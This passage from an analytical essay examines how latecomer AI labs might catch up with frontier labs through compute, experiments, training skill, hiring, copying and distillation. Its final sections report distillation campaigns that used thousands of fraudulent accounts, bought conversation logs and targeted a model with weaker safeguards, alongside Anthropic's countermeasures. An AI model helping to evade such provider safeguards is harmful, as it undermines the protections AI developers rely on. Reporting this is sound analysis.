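Compute is the computing capacity that a lab uses to train, test and run models, and it is the easiest of the six stocks to buy. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, measures it in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 100,000 units at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, most of them rented from cloud companies. The five labs with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's supply, so a latecomer could try to outbid the many other users rather than those five labs.

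A lab can even rent data centres from competitors. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which xAI had built for itself, and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI put the price at up to $15 billion a year. Much as Barney's theory would predict, the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% in the year by May 2026, and Epoch thought demand from Anthropic and OpenAI was the most likely cause.

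A lab that needs compute quickly typically pays more for it. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and buys short-term compute when demand exceeds that capacity, which typically costs more per unit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Construction and installation can be quick. xAI built the first phase of its Colossus 1 data center in 122 days in 2024, and the cloud company CoreWeave cut its installation time for delivered hardware from about three months to a few weeks during 2025. A latecomer probably waits longer for chips and an electricity connection than for construction.

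Supply is growing quickly, though. By Epoch AI's count, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the previous quarter. That is more than OpenAI's stock at the end of 2025.

AI chips improve by about 30% a year in value for money, so an old chip should lose value steadily, but the shortage has recently outweighed this. Rents for four-year-old H100s had begun to soar by the spring of 2026, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). Compute also has no causal ambiguity, because it is clear what a chip contributes. Of the five properties that make a stock hard to imitate, compute mainly has a mild time compression diseconomy. It also has some interconnectedness, because a lab with more revenue can sign larger contracts.

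### What the experiments cost

Most of a lab's research compute goes to work that customers never see. Besides the final training run, which produces the released model, a lab pays for small experiments, artificial training data and models that it will never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how three companies divided their budgets:

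| Company | Period | R&D compute | Final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million |

MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong. The spending shares are rough, partly because Denain and Wu had to estimate how efficiently each company used its chips. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model and falls to about 12% without it. The shares measure money rather than computation. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a final run does, so they would make up a smaller share of the computation than of the spending.

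Experiments can cost more than the final training run. Suppose the final run costs $100 million. The lab first tries 200 ideas on small models at $500,000 each. It then tests the best 20 at a larger scale for $5 million each, because an idea that helps a small model may do nothing for a big one. Finally, it rehearses the final run with four combinations of the surviving ideas, at $25 million each. Engineers often call these derisking runs. The experiments cost $300 million in total, so the final run accounts for a quarter of the $400 million spent. Failed runs and abandoned models would lower that share further.

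The leaders still spend heavily on research. Anthropic spent about $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% of that went to training, research and internal use, but the estimate doesn't separate experiments from final training runs.

A follower ought to be able to skip much of this, because it can see which approaches worked for the leader. If so, final runs should take up a larger share of its budget than of the leader's. MiniMax fits that prediction if its video model counts, and Z.ai doesn't, so Denain and Wu called the evidence inconclusive. In absolute terms, though, OpenAI spent roughly 24 times as much as Z.ai and 41 times as much as MiniMax on everything except final runs. Followers evidently can get by with far fewer experiments if they are content to end up some way behind the frontier, as those two companies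 did.

A follower still has to find out how to make a known idea work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. And after OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several labs produced their own within months, sometimes with several times less compute. Seven months is quick for scientists but a long time in a field where the leading model changes every few weeks. According to the same essay, even a follower that understood a rival's new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for its own training run. The leader would keep working during those months too.

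A follower also has to repeat some tests because the best settings for a leader's data and chips may be wrong for its own. If the leader changed ten things at once, an outsider who sees a better model can't tell which change mattered. The leader may not know either, a problem Dierickx and Cool call causal ambiguity.

Experimental results lose value quickly. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates of how fast algorithms improve. The average implies that the compute needed to reach a given performance falls by a factor of about 2.5 each year, with a plausible range of about 1.5 to 7.5. At the average rate, a lab that did not improve its algorithms for a year would need about 2.5 times the compute of one that kept up. A latecomer can ignore most of what the leader learned three years ago.

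### What goes wrong in a large run

Tacit knowledge is skill that people have but can't fully write down, and large training runs require a lot of it. Thousands of chips share the same calculation and have to stay in sync, so one broken chip can stop all of them. Engineers also watch the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts its training data. The loss should fall smoothly, and when it jumps, somebody has to decide whether to wait, go back to an earlier saved copy of the model or change a setting. Each day of hesitation wastes expensive computing time.

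Meta's researchers published an unusually frank record of this in 2022, when they released OPT-175B, a model roughly the size of OpenAI's GPT-3. They trained it on 992 chips for about two months. Hardware failures forced them to restart the run by hand at least 35 times and replace more than 100 machines. The loss also shot up several times, and certain values in the model's last layer tended to spike when it did. The researchers could usually rescue the run by going back to an earlier copy of the model and lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the model. Having watched those spikes would help an engineer recognise the next one sooner.

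Some of that skill later became software. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days on a cluster of about 16,000 chips, or about one every three hours. Only three needed significant manual work, and automated systems handled the rest. The cluster was sixteen times the size of the one used for OPT, yet its operators had far less to do. A company therefore seems able to learn how to handle broken hardware once and then reuse that skill.

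Fixing faults in the training itself is harder to automate, because the faults change with each new design. Marin, an open research project, published a retrospective in 2025 on its 32-billion-parameter model. The loss began to spike during training, and after milder remedies failed, the team changed the model's architecture mid-run. Moonshot's *Kimi K2* report (2025) describes a medium-sized trial of a new training method in which some internal values soon passed 1,000, a sign that training was becoming unstable. The researchers devised a way to cap them, and the full run processed 15.5 trillion tokens (fragments of text) without a loss spike.

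Moonshot found the problem cheaply because it ran a trial first, and the need for such trials is one reason experiments take so much of the budget. It then published the fix, so latecomers can use it for free. A latecomer that reads every such report will know the faults other people have met, but it will still run into its own, and its staff can practise only as often as the lab does a large run. If each run takes three months and the company can afford one at a time, its engineers see four a year.

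A latecomer can gain this skill faster by hiring people who have already trained large models, since their tacit knowledge moves with them. For the same reason, a leader can lose in a week what its engineers took years to learn. It is hard to say how long a company needs to build this skill from nothing. Meta's OPT team went from starting the project to a trained model in about two and a half months, but Meta had employed AI researchers for years and was copying a two-year-old result.

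### Software and routines

Training software splits a model and its data across thousands of chips, saves copies of the model, and restarts the work after a failure. A newcomer can download a good deal of it. OpenAI did not release the software it had used for GPT-3 in 2020, but within about a year researchers at Nvidia and elsewhere had published Megatron-LM code that could train models of that size. Others built on that code, including Meta, which used it for OPT. Public code rarely covers everything a frontier lab does. Anthropic, for instance, uses four families of chips, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so its engineers have to keep their software working on all of them. A latecomer with only Nvidia chips avoids that work but loses the freedom to buy whatever chips are available.

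Software erodes as chips and model designs change. Meta had plenty of training software but rebuilt it when it tried to return to the frontier. AI has also shortened the work of building software more than that of building a lab's other assets. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of value, since AI tools tend to write more lines for the same function. Thomas Kwa of the evaluation organisation METR tried to allow for that and estimated that coding agents had multiplied an Anthropic researcher's output by about 2.5 (Kwa, 2026). Latecomers can rent similar agents, so code may be a weaker barrier than it was when people wrote it by hand.

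A team's routines are settled ways of working that it cannot buy, such as how it decides which experiments get chips, who may stop a failing run, and how the pre-training group tells the reinforcement learning group about a change. Rapid hiring may strain these routines, as rapid growth seems to have done at the fertility clinics. But Tadepalli cites an estimate that OpenAI's staff multiplied by about 2.3 a year, so a lab can more than double annually and remain at the frontier. OpenAI, however, started that growth with a team that already worked well, and each newcomer had colleagues to learn from. Reorganisations and departures destroy routines immediately.

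### Data and the coding-agent loop

Most pre-training text comes from the web and books, where leaders have little advantage. Material for reinforcement learning is scarcer. This training needs environments, which are tasks that come with a way to check the answer. A lab can commission environments from specialist suppliers, and can also distil a stronger model by training on its outputs. Distillation is limited because models learn to reason in many kinds of environment largely through their own trial and error, so Epoch AI expects followers to need their own environments.

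Users are another source, and users of coding agents are an especially good one. When a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug, the agent edits several files and runs the tests, and the programmer accepts the result, corrects it or gives up. If its terms allow, the lab now has a realistic task, an attempt at it and evidence of whether the attempt worked. It can restore the original code, give its next model the same task and use the tests to check the result. If the next model is better, more programmers use it and produce more tasks. This is interconnectedness, and it closely resembles Dierickx and Cool's example of the manufacturer that learns from its service network.

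The best public evidence that the loop works comes from the coding tool Cursor, which SpaceX later bought. *Improving Cursor Tab with Online RL* (2025) describes how Cursor trains the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The model handled more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor trained it on whether programmers accepted or ignored its suggestions. The company could release a new version and collect the data for the next step in about two hours. One resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them 28% more often.

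This doesn't prove much about frontier models. A programmer judges a suggested edit within a second, whereas an agent that works for hours may produce code whose faults appear a month later. The leading labs also don't train on business customers' data by default, so they learn from a much smaller group than you would expect from their revenue. They have published little about how much users' work improves their models. Old records probably lose value quickly too, since a model can't learn anything from a task it always solves.

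The financial link between customers and research is easier to see. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. After the cost of serving customers, partner fees and marketing, it kept about 66% of the 2026 figure, or nearly $11 billion. Tom's Hardware estimated that it spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use. Customers also compete with researchers for chips. Anthropic told investors that demand had consistently exceeded its compute, and its attempts to free up capacity accidentally made its coding agent, Claude Code, worse at least three times, as Second Thoughts recounts. But serving customers took at most 27% of its compute in 2026, down from at most 44% a year earlier, so on balance customers seem to be paying for the research while leaving compute available for it.

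A latecomer with a rich parent company can replace customers' money more easily than their work, unless it buys a company that already has the users.

### How well research runs in parallel

How much more a latecomer pays to move faster depends on the returns exponent λ, and nobody knows its value for AI research precisely. Philip Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, wrote that the limits on parallel work have "barely been studied" (Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*).

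Tadepalli explains that past growth can't settle the value of λ. Progress depends on both λ and how quickly ideas get harder to find, and researchers can estimate only the ratio of the two from historical data. Suppose that every doubling of total research has doubled the efficiency of AI. That would happen if λ were 1 and ideas got harder at a certain rate, but also if λ were 0.5 and they got harder half as fast. Central estimates of the ratio run from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models, and Tadepalli's own is 1.07. The ratio is enough for a forecaster who expects research effort to keep growing as it has, but a latecomer that wants to do three years' work in one needs λ itself, especially as the leaders have already found many of the ideas it is looking for.

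Forecasters therefore assume values. Kwa uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of research equals the speed of researchers to the power 0.55, multiplied by compute to the power 0.45. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives human or AI thinking a weight of 0.7, because labour accounts for about 70% of American R&D spending in general. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that progress in algorithms depends only on experiment compute. These input weights don't yet include the waste from adding people.

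Greenblatt's formula concerns researchers who work faster, but a latecomer can only hire more researchers. Suppose, pessimistically, that doubling the number of researchers is equivalent to making them work 1.32 times as fast, an exponent of 0.4. Then a lab that doubles both its headcount and its compute goes about 1.6 times as fast, and its overall λ is about 0.67. Halving the schedule would cost 41% more in total. If extra people caused no waste, λ would be 1.

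Experiments with AI agents suggest much lower values of λ. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working in parallel beat a single agent's best score on one optimisation problem by 21%, but did no better than one agent at improving the training of a small language model. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) found that 20 independent agents achieved between 60% and 94% of the gain from about 100. If that gain is a fair measure of progress, λ over that range is about 0.04 to 0.32. At 0.3, a lab that halves its schedule pays five times as much.

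Those numbers probably exaggerate the problem for a whole lab. The agents in such tests are copies of one model, so they tend to have the same ideas, while a lab's staff have different training and can find a wider range of improvements. Returns also always fall near the limit on tasks where performance has one. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) compares agents to a short robot that can reach only the low apples. As of March 2026, an agent could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of a professional's work, but running it twice didn't yield two weeks' worth.

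How the agents are organised also matters. When they worked in teams, each extra agent between the tenth and the twentieth added 1.27% to the score, compared with 0.64% for agents working alone. Simply letting agents talk to each other helped on some tasks but not others. *AIRA_2* (2026), which fitted one formula to research agents across many settings, found diminishing returns to both agents and hours, and found that extra agents help most when each has enough time to do meaningful work.

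The estimates are lower when the extra workers resemble one another or work on a narrow problem, and higher when compute grows along with the workforce and the work is divided well. For a lab that expands everything together, a value between 0.5 and 0.9 seems reasonable, though this is a judgement from thin evidence. In that range, halving the schedule raises the total cost by 8% to 100%.

A constant λ may also be the wrong description. Trammell thinks research can absorb only so much effort at one time, whatever the budget. Each step of a training run can start only after the previous one finishes, so more chips allow more runs side by side, but only faster chips or better methods shorten a single run. A limit of this kind would give AI research the minimum duration that the strong claim requires. Trammell thinks coordination tools, such as Anthropic's teams of agents, raise the limit over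 time.

### Whether chips can replace researchers

Latecomers with rich parent companies often have plenty of chips but too few experienced researchers. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, a lab can make up for scarce researchers with more compute. If it is zero, the two work only in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The result depended on how they measured compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the labs bought far more of it per employee, which gives an elasticity of 2.58, meaning that chips replace people easily. But the largest models also grew, and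 an experiment close to their size became more expensive faster than salaries rose. When Whitfill and Wu counted those experiments instead of raw compute, the elasticity was about zero, meaning that chips barely replace people at all.

The data are too limited to show which of the two is right. There are 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that each lab's research compute was always a third of its training compute. The answer may depend on the kind of research. A researcher can test a new way of cleaning data on a small model, but checking whether a method still works at full scale requires a full-scale run.

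If a latecomer's compute and researchers matter equally, and it gets ten times the compute with the same staff, an elasticity of 2.58 means its effective research effort is multiplied by 4.6. At an elasticity of zero, its effort doesn't rise at all. Tadepalli uses 0.61 for a related question, how well AI systems running on a lab's chips can take over from human researchers. At that elasticity, ten times the compute gives 2.1 times the effort, and unlimited compute gives just under three times. The latecomer then can't reach the leader by buying chips alone if the leader's researchers are, say, four times as effective.

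Tadepalli also doubts that large numbers can replace exceptional people. The usual models of research imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better work than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli calls this implausible. AI agents may change how well chips can substitute for researchers, since they turn compute directly into research work. By Greenblatt's formula, Kwa's 2.5-fold gain in researchers' output would speed up research as a whole by a factor of about 1.7. A latecomer can rent the agents that leaders sell, but leaders may hold back their best ones. For a time in the spring of 2026, Anthropic let only its own staff and some cybersecurity specialists use Mythos.

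### Buying, building and decay

The build times in this table are the fastest public examples, and most come from organisations that already had related experience, so a newcomer will probably take longer.

| Stock | Can a latecomer buy it? | Shortest build time on record | How fast it erodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Yes, at a higher price for quick delivery | 122 days for the first phase of Colossus 1 | New chips are about 30% better value each year, though shortages have recently raised the price of old ones |
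| Results of past experiments | Partly, from publications and new hires | A few months for reasoning models; seven months for a near-copy of AlphaFold 2 | Staying still for a year means needing about 2.5 times the compute of a lab that kept up |
| Skill in large training runs | Only by hiring people who have it | About two and a half months for OPT-175B, by a company with years of AI research behind it | Suddenly, when engineers leave; gradually, as designs change |
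| Training software | Much of it is free; the rest is in-house | About a year for public code that could train a model of GPT-3's size | With each new generation of chips and models |
| Data and environments | Environments, yes; users' records, mainly by buying a company that has them | No public figure for a full set of environments; about two hours for one round of Cursor's user data | As soon as models can reliably solve the tasks |
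| Team routines | No, unless a whole team moves together | No public figure | At once, after a reorganisation or many departures |

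## Shortcuts for latecomers: hiring, copying and distillation

A latecomer can sometimes avoid rebuilding the stocks that take longest to build by hiring people who already have the know-how, copying a method that a leader has shown to work, or distilling a stronger model. All of these cost much less than repeating the leader's work, but none transfers everything.

### What a new hire brings

Researchers who change employers take what they remember. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report, that some technical insights fit into a few sentences, while others are whole training pipelines with tens of thousands of lines of code. A new hire can explain a tuning trick on the first day. A pipeline stays with the old employer, along with the records of failed experiments and the colleagues who understood its other parts. Someone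 who worked on it can rebuild it faster than a stranger could, but the new employer still has to pay for the work and wait for it.

Small insights can be very valuable. RAND's example is the attention mechanism, which is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call and is part of the transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models. However, such an insight is worth most before other labs have it.

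In *How useful is the information you get*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that the private information from a job at a frontier AI company is as useful as a crystal ball showing him everything he would otherwise learn 2.5 months later. The median view of the AI company staff he asked was similar. The advantage is limited because employees mostly learn their own company's secrets, rumours travel between companies, and labs now tend to release models soon after finishing them.

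If algorithms improve at the average rate Tadepalli calculated, a lab that is 2.5 months ahead needs about 17% less compute for the same result. That saving is useful but wouldn't let a latecomer catch up with a leader.

A latecomer would probably gain more than this. Shlegeris ranked algorithms and model designs last among the information that helps make AI go well, but a latecomer would want them badly. He also hears gossip that a less well-connected company would miss. And he counted only information, while a hire also brings skill, such as knowing what to do when the loss jumps during a training run.

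Some secrets are also much bigger than the average. According to Shlegeris, OpenAI had the work that led to its reasoning model o1 about ten months before releasing the model, and finished pre-training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. A researcher who left OpenAI at the right moment would have taken much more than 2.5 months' worth of information.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected secrets to become far more valuable. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he forecast that within a few years algorithmic breakthroughs would matter more than a computing cluster 10 or 100 times larger. He reasoned that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, and that the leading labs had stopped publishing. He also expected labs to run out of data soon if they only scaled up existing methods, which would put whoever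 found the next method far ahead.

At the rate of algorithmic progress Aschenbrenner assumed, a tenfold advantage takes about two years to build and a hundredfold advantage about four. A lead of 2.5 months is worth only about 27% more compute. The forecast therefore depends on how long labs can keep their secrets. Aschenbrenner thought they could keep them for years with much better security, but complained that they were leaking them at parties and through office windows. If he was right about the leaks, we should expect a small information advantage.

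So far the forecast looks too strong. The next method did arrive, with o1, but other labs had their own versions within months. A lab could still find something that its rivals can't work out from the finished product. Shlegeris also expects insiders' advantage to grow again if AI starts to speed up the leader's own research.

Leaders can limit what one person carries away. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways for insights to leak and described five levels of protection, based partly on a workshop with 20 experts. Their central measure is compartmentalisation, or dividing up information so that few people know all of it. At the two highest levels, a lab would also need isolated facilities and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Under the theory of asset stocks, protection this strict may slow a leader's own accumulation of know-how, because a pre-training group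 that can't talk freely to the reinforcement learning group will learn more slowly.

The law gives leading labs only partial protection. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based, voids nearly all non-compete agreements, so an employer there usually can't stop a researcher from joining a rival. British courts will enforce a reasonable non-compete, so a lab that hires in London may have to wait. A six-month wait would use up most of the value of inside information worth 2.5 months, but the researcher's skill would keep its value.

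Trade-secret law protects confidential files and methods, but not general expertise. In 2017 Waymo, Google's self-driving sister company, sued Uber, alleging that an engineer had downloaded about 14,000 confidential files before leaving. Uber settled a year later for shares worth about $245 million. Courts will find it much harder to police what a new hire remembers than which files they bring.

Followers also lose people to leaders. Epoch AI notes that some researchers have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as France's Mistral, but others move the opposite way, often for money. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at China's DeepSeek. A latecomer with enough money can outbid leaders for researchers, as Meta tried to do. Hiring a leader's researchers gives the latecomer skill and takes some from the leader, whereas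 a leader keeps any information that leaks.

### Knowing that it works

A follower also benefits from knowing that something is possible. Suppose a lab gives an untested method a 10% chance of success, the project costs $50 million, and success would be worth $300 million. The expected payoff is $30 million, less than the cost, so the lab shouldn't try. If a competitor then releases a product that clearly uses the method, the lab might raise its estimate to 80%. The expected payoff rises to $240 million, and the lab should start the project. The release has removed most of the risk without revealing any technical details.

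*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies published by Rethink Priorities in 2022, found that Google's AI labs and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power to build a model like GPT-3 when OpenAI published it in May 2020. They seem not to have understood how useful such a model would be, or how predictably language models improved as they were made larger. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months. Rethink Priorities estimated that without the publication of GPT-3 and the research behind it, another lab would have needed about six months to discover either of these things, with a range of one to eighteen months.

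For other organisations the main obstacle was compute, followed by expertise. The first successful explicit attempt to replicate GPT-3 was Meta's OPT-175B, which came 23 months later. Meta's team needed only about two and a half months for the project, so most of the delay was time before anybody started, and a long lag is weak evidence that something is hard to copy. Waiting also reduced the total compute cost, which Rethink Priorities put at about $49 million for GPT-3 and $6 million for OPT. Much of the saving came from newer chips.

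Money could also replace some of the expertise. Rethink Priorities estimated that only the top three to seven labs had the talent and hardware to replicate GPT-3 on a compute budget of about $2 million. With about $10 million, a company could afford more failed attempts and less efficient training, and would need only about four people with two years of relevant experience between them. The figures are rough and describe models far smaller than today's, but they support the weak claim about speed, since a less skilled team could do the same job by spending more.

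OpenAI's o1 is a more recent case. Shlegeris traces the work behind it to November 2023 at the latest, when outsiders knew it as Q*. Secrecy protected OpenAI's lead for at least ten months, until it released o1 in September 2024. DeepSeek published its own reasoning model, R1, about four months later, in January 2025. DeepSeek may already have been working on something similar, so four months may understate how long copying takes. Academics took seven months to nearly reproduce AlphaFold 2, with much less money.

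Followers can copy only what they can see. RAND's report contrasts the idea of a reasoning model, which any user can recognise, with a subtle training trick that leaves no obvious trace in the product. Copying therefore closes the most visible part of a gap first, and a leader with many small, invisible tricks may keep the rest of its lead for longer.

### Why copying takes know-how

A company needs some knowledge of its own to use knowledge from outside. In 1990 the economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal called the ability to use outside knowledge absorptive capacity, and argued that it depends mostly on what a firm already knows. They thought a firm's research both produces new results and makes the firm better at recognising and using other people's.

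Their formal model, published a year earlier, expresses this in a short formula:

new know-how = own research + γ × (leaked share × rivals' research + public science)

Here γ (gamma) is absorptive capacity, the fraction of outside knowledge that the firm can use. It lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the firm's own research. Suppose a leader produces 100 units of know-how, 60% of it leaks, and there is no new public science. A follower that does 10 units of its own research might use a fifth of the leak, and would gain 10 + 12 = 22 units. A follower that does 25 units might use half, and would gain 25 + 30 = 55. The second follower gains 33 more units of know-how by doing 15 more units of research.

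This may be one reason why followers such as Z.ai and MiniMax still spend most of their research compute on experiments. It also explains why GPT-3's publication helped DeepMind much sooner than it helped most others. According to RAND's report, a stolen training recipe is likewise of little use without the compute, data and engineers to carry it out. A latecomer without a team will therefore get little from the leaders' papers, products and gossip until it hires one, and a team that already works well together will get the most.

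### How distillation works

Distillation lets a follower learn from a finished model instead of a method, by training a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. In the original technique from 2015, the student learned to match the probabilities that the teacher gave to each possible answer. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the word now usually means a simpler process, in which the follower sends prompts to a stronger model and trains its own model to predict the answers. The follower can also have the teacher write practice tasks or grade the student's attempts for use in reinforcement learning.

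Labs routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, describes it as transferring skills from large models to smaller ones with minimal loss. How small the loss is depends on the student and the test. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several versions of Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Epoch AI compared their scores:

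| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, distilled | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, distilled | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

AIME and MATH are sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions. The 7-billion-parameter model almost matches R1 on MATH, the easiest of the three, but scores about 24 points lower on AIME and 22 lower on GPQA. The smallest student scores only about nine points above the 25% expected from guessing on GPQA's four-option questions. Science questions need a lot of stored knowledge, and a small model has less room for it. Even the largest student scores about nine points below R1 on GPQA,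 although it has nearly as many active parameters, the adjustable numbers a model uses for each piece of text.

Epoch AI tentatively guesses, from patchy evidence, that distillation can give a lab the same broad abilities with several times less compute. The distilled Qwen models seemed to need several times less pre-training compute when judged on GPQA alone, and at least a hundred times less when judged on MATH. Olmo 3, an open model trained partly by distillation, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text, though other improvements contributed. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to OpenAI's smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But small distilled models often do worse on tests of broad knowledge, so a few benchmark scores can make a distilled model look better than it is.

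These savings apply to training a model, but most research compute goes to experiments. If final training runs take 20% of a lab's research compute and distillation cuts the compute they need by 80%, the lab saves 16% of the total. It saves more if the teacher's outputs also let it skip experiments. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, believes distillation extracts the results of the leader's reinforcement learning. He told Fox News, in *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, that the copying labs' gains were "meaningful" and "substantial", but Anthropic couldn't quantify them precisely.

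### The dispute over Claude's outputs

In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, mostly about coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek in a letter to Congress earlier that month, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

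By September, Anthropic had counted further campaigns from seven Chinese labs (*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, 2026). The largest, Alibaba's, involved nine times as many exchanges as all the campaigns Anthropic had reported in February combined.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
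| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai | none | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | none | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count |

The seventh company, SenseTime, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, according to Anthropic. The numbers measure how much the labs collected, not how much they learned. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since it sells access to Claude, supports American limits on chip exports to China, and argues that distillation strengthens the case for those limits. Still, companies don't usually run millions of exchanges a day through hidden accounts unless they consider the results useful.

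The American government went further in September 2026, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies called distillation the core of six Chinese companies' strategy. They listed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but both came out months after R1's release. The agencies may have meant later updates of R1 and V3, or they may have been careless. Either way, the list doesn't explain how DeepSeek built the original R1.

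The sharpest dispute is about Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable to develop K3, according to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*. One pseudonymous commentator objected that Moonshot was testing K3 before Fable had been available long enough to distill. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reported that researchers said evidence was lacking, and that some pointed to K3's own technical innovations.

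Some evidence links K3 to Claude in general. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's Russian-language article *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This could result from distillation or from Claude's answers being common on the web, and it doesn't point to Fable specifically. In its September account of Moonshot, Anthropic describes requests that went mostly to its Opus models. The three agencies nevertheless repeated the claim about Fable without publishing the data. It seems likely that Moonshot trained on Claude's outputs, but how much of K3's ability came from them is unknown.

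### Closing the route

Anthropic at first defended against distillation mostly by spotting suspicious accounts and sharing information about them with other labs. It later made Claude's outputs less useful to copy. Claude now summarises its reasoning instead of showing it in full, and new accounts can no longer alter the earlier parts of a conversation that the reasoning depended on. In October Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that the new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts and put its false alarm rate below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

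Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. A 90% cut would leave MiniMax with 10 billion tokens, still more than the R1 figure, while a 99% cut would leave it with 1 billion, well below it. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic's figures cover only reasoning tokens and a large student model may need more data than a small one.

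Copiers can also turn to other sources. Anthropic observed Z.ai give up on copying Fable's cybersecurity skills and switch to an older Claude model and another American lab's best model, whose safeguards Z.ai judged weaker. Others buy logs of ordinary customers' conversations with the models, a practice that Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes as much harder to stop. Lambert points out in *How distillation is used today* that the best models with public weights now make good teachers, and their owners can't block anyone from using them.

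If the leaders did block distillation completely, Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback for some labs. Independent labs would suffer most, because large companies such as Xiaomi and ByteDance have plenty of data from their own products. The American agencies' claim that distillation is the core of the Chinese strategy implies a much more serious loss. The October defences are a test of these two views, but models trained since then will take some time to appear.

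### Near the frontier, but not past it

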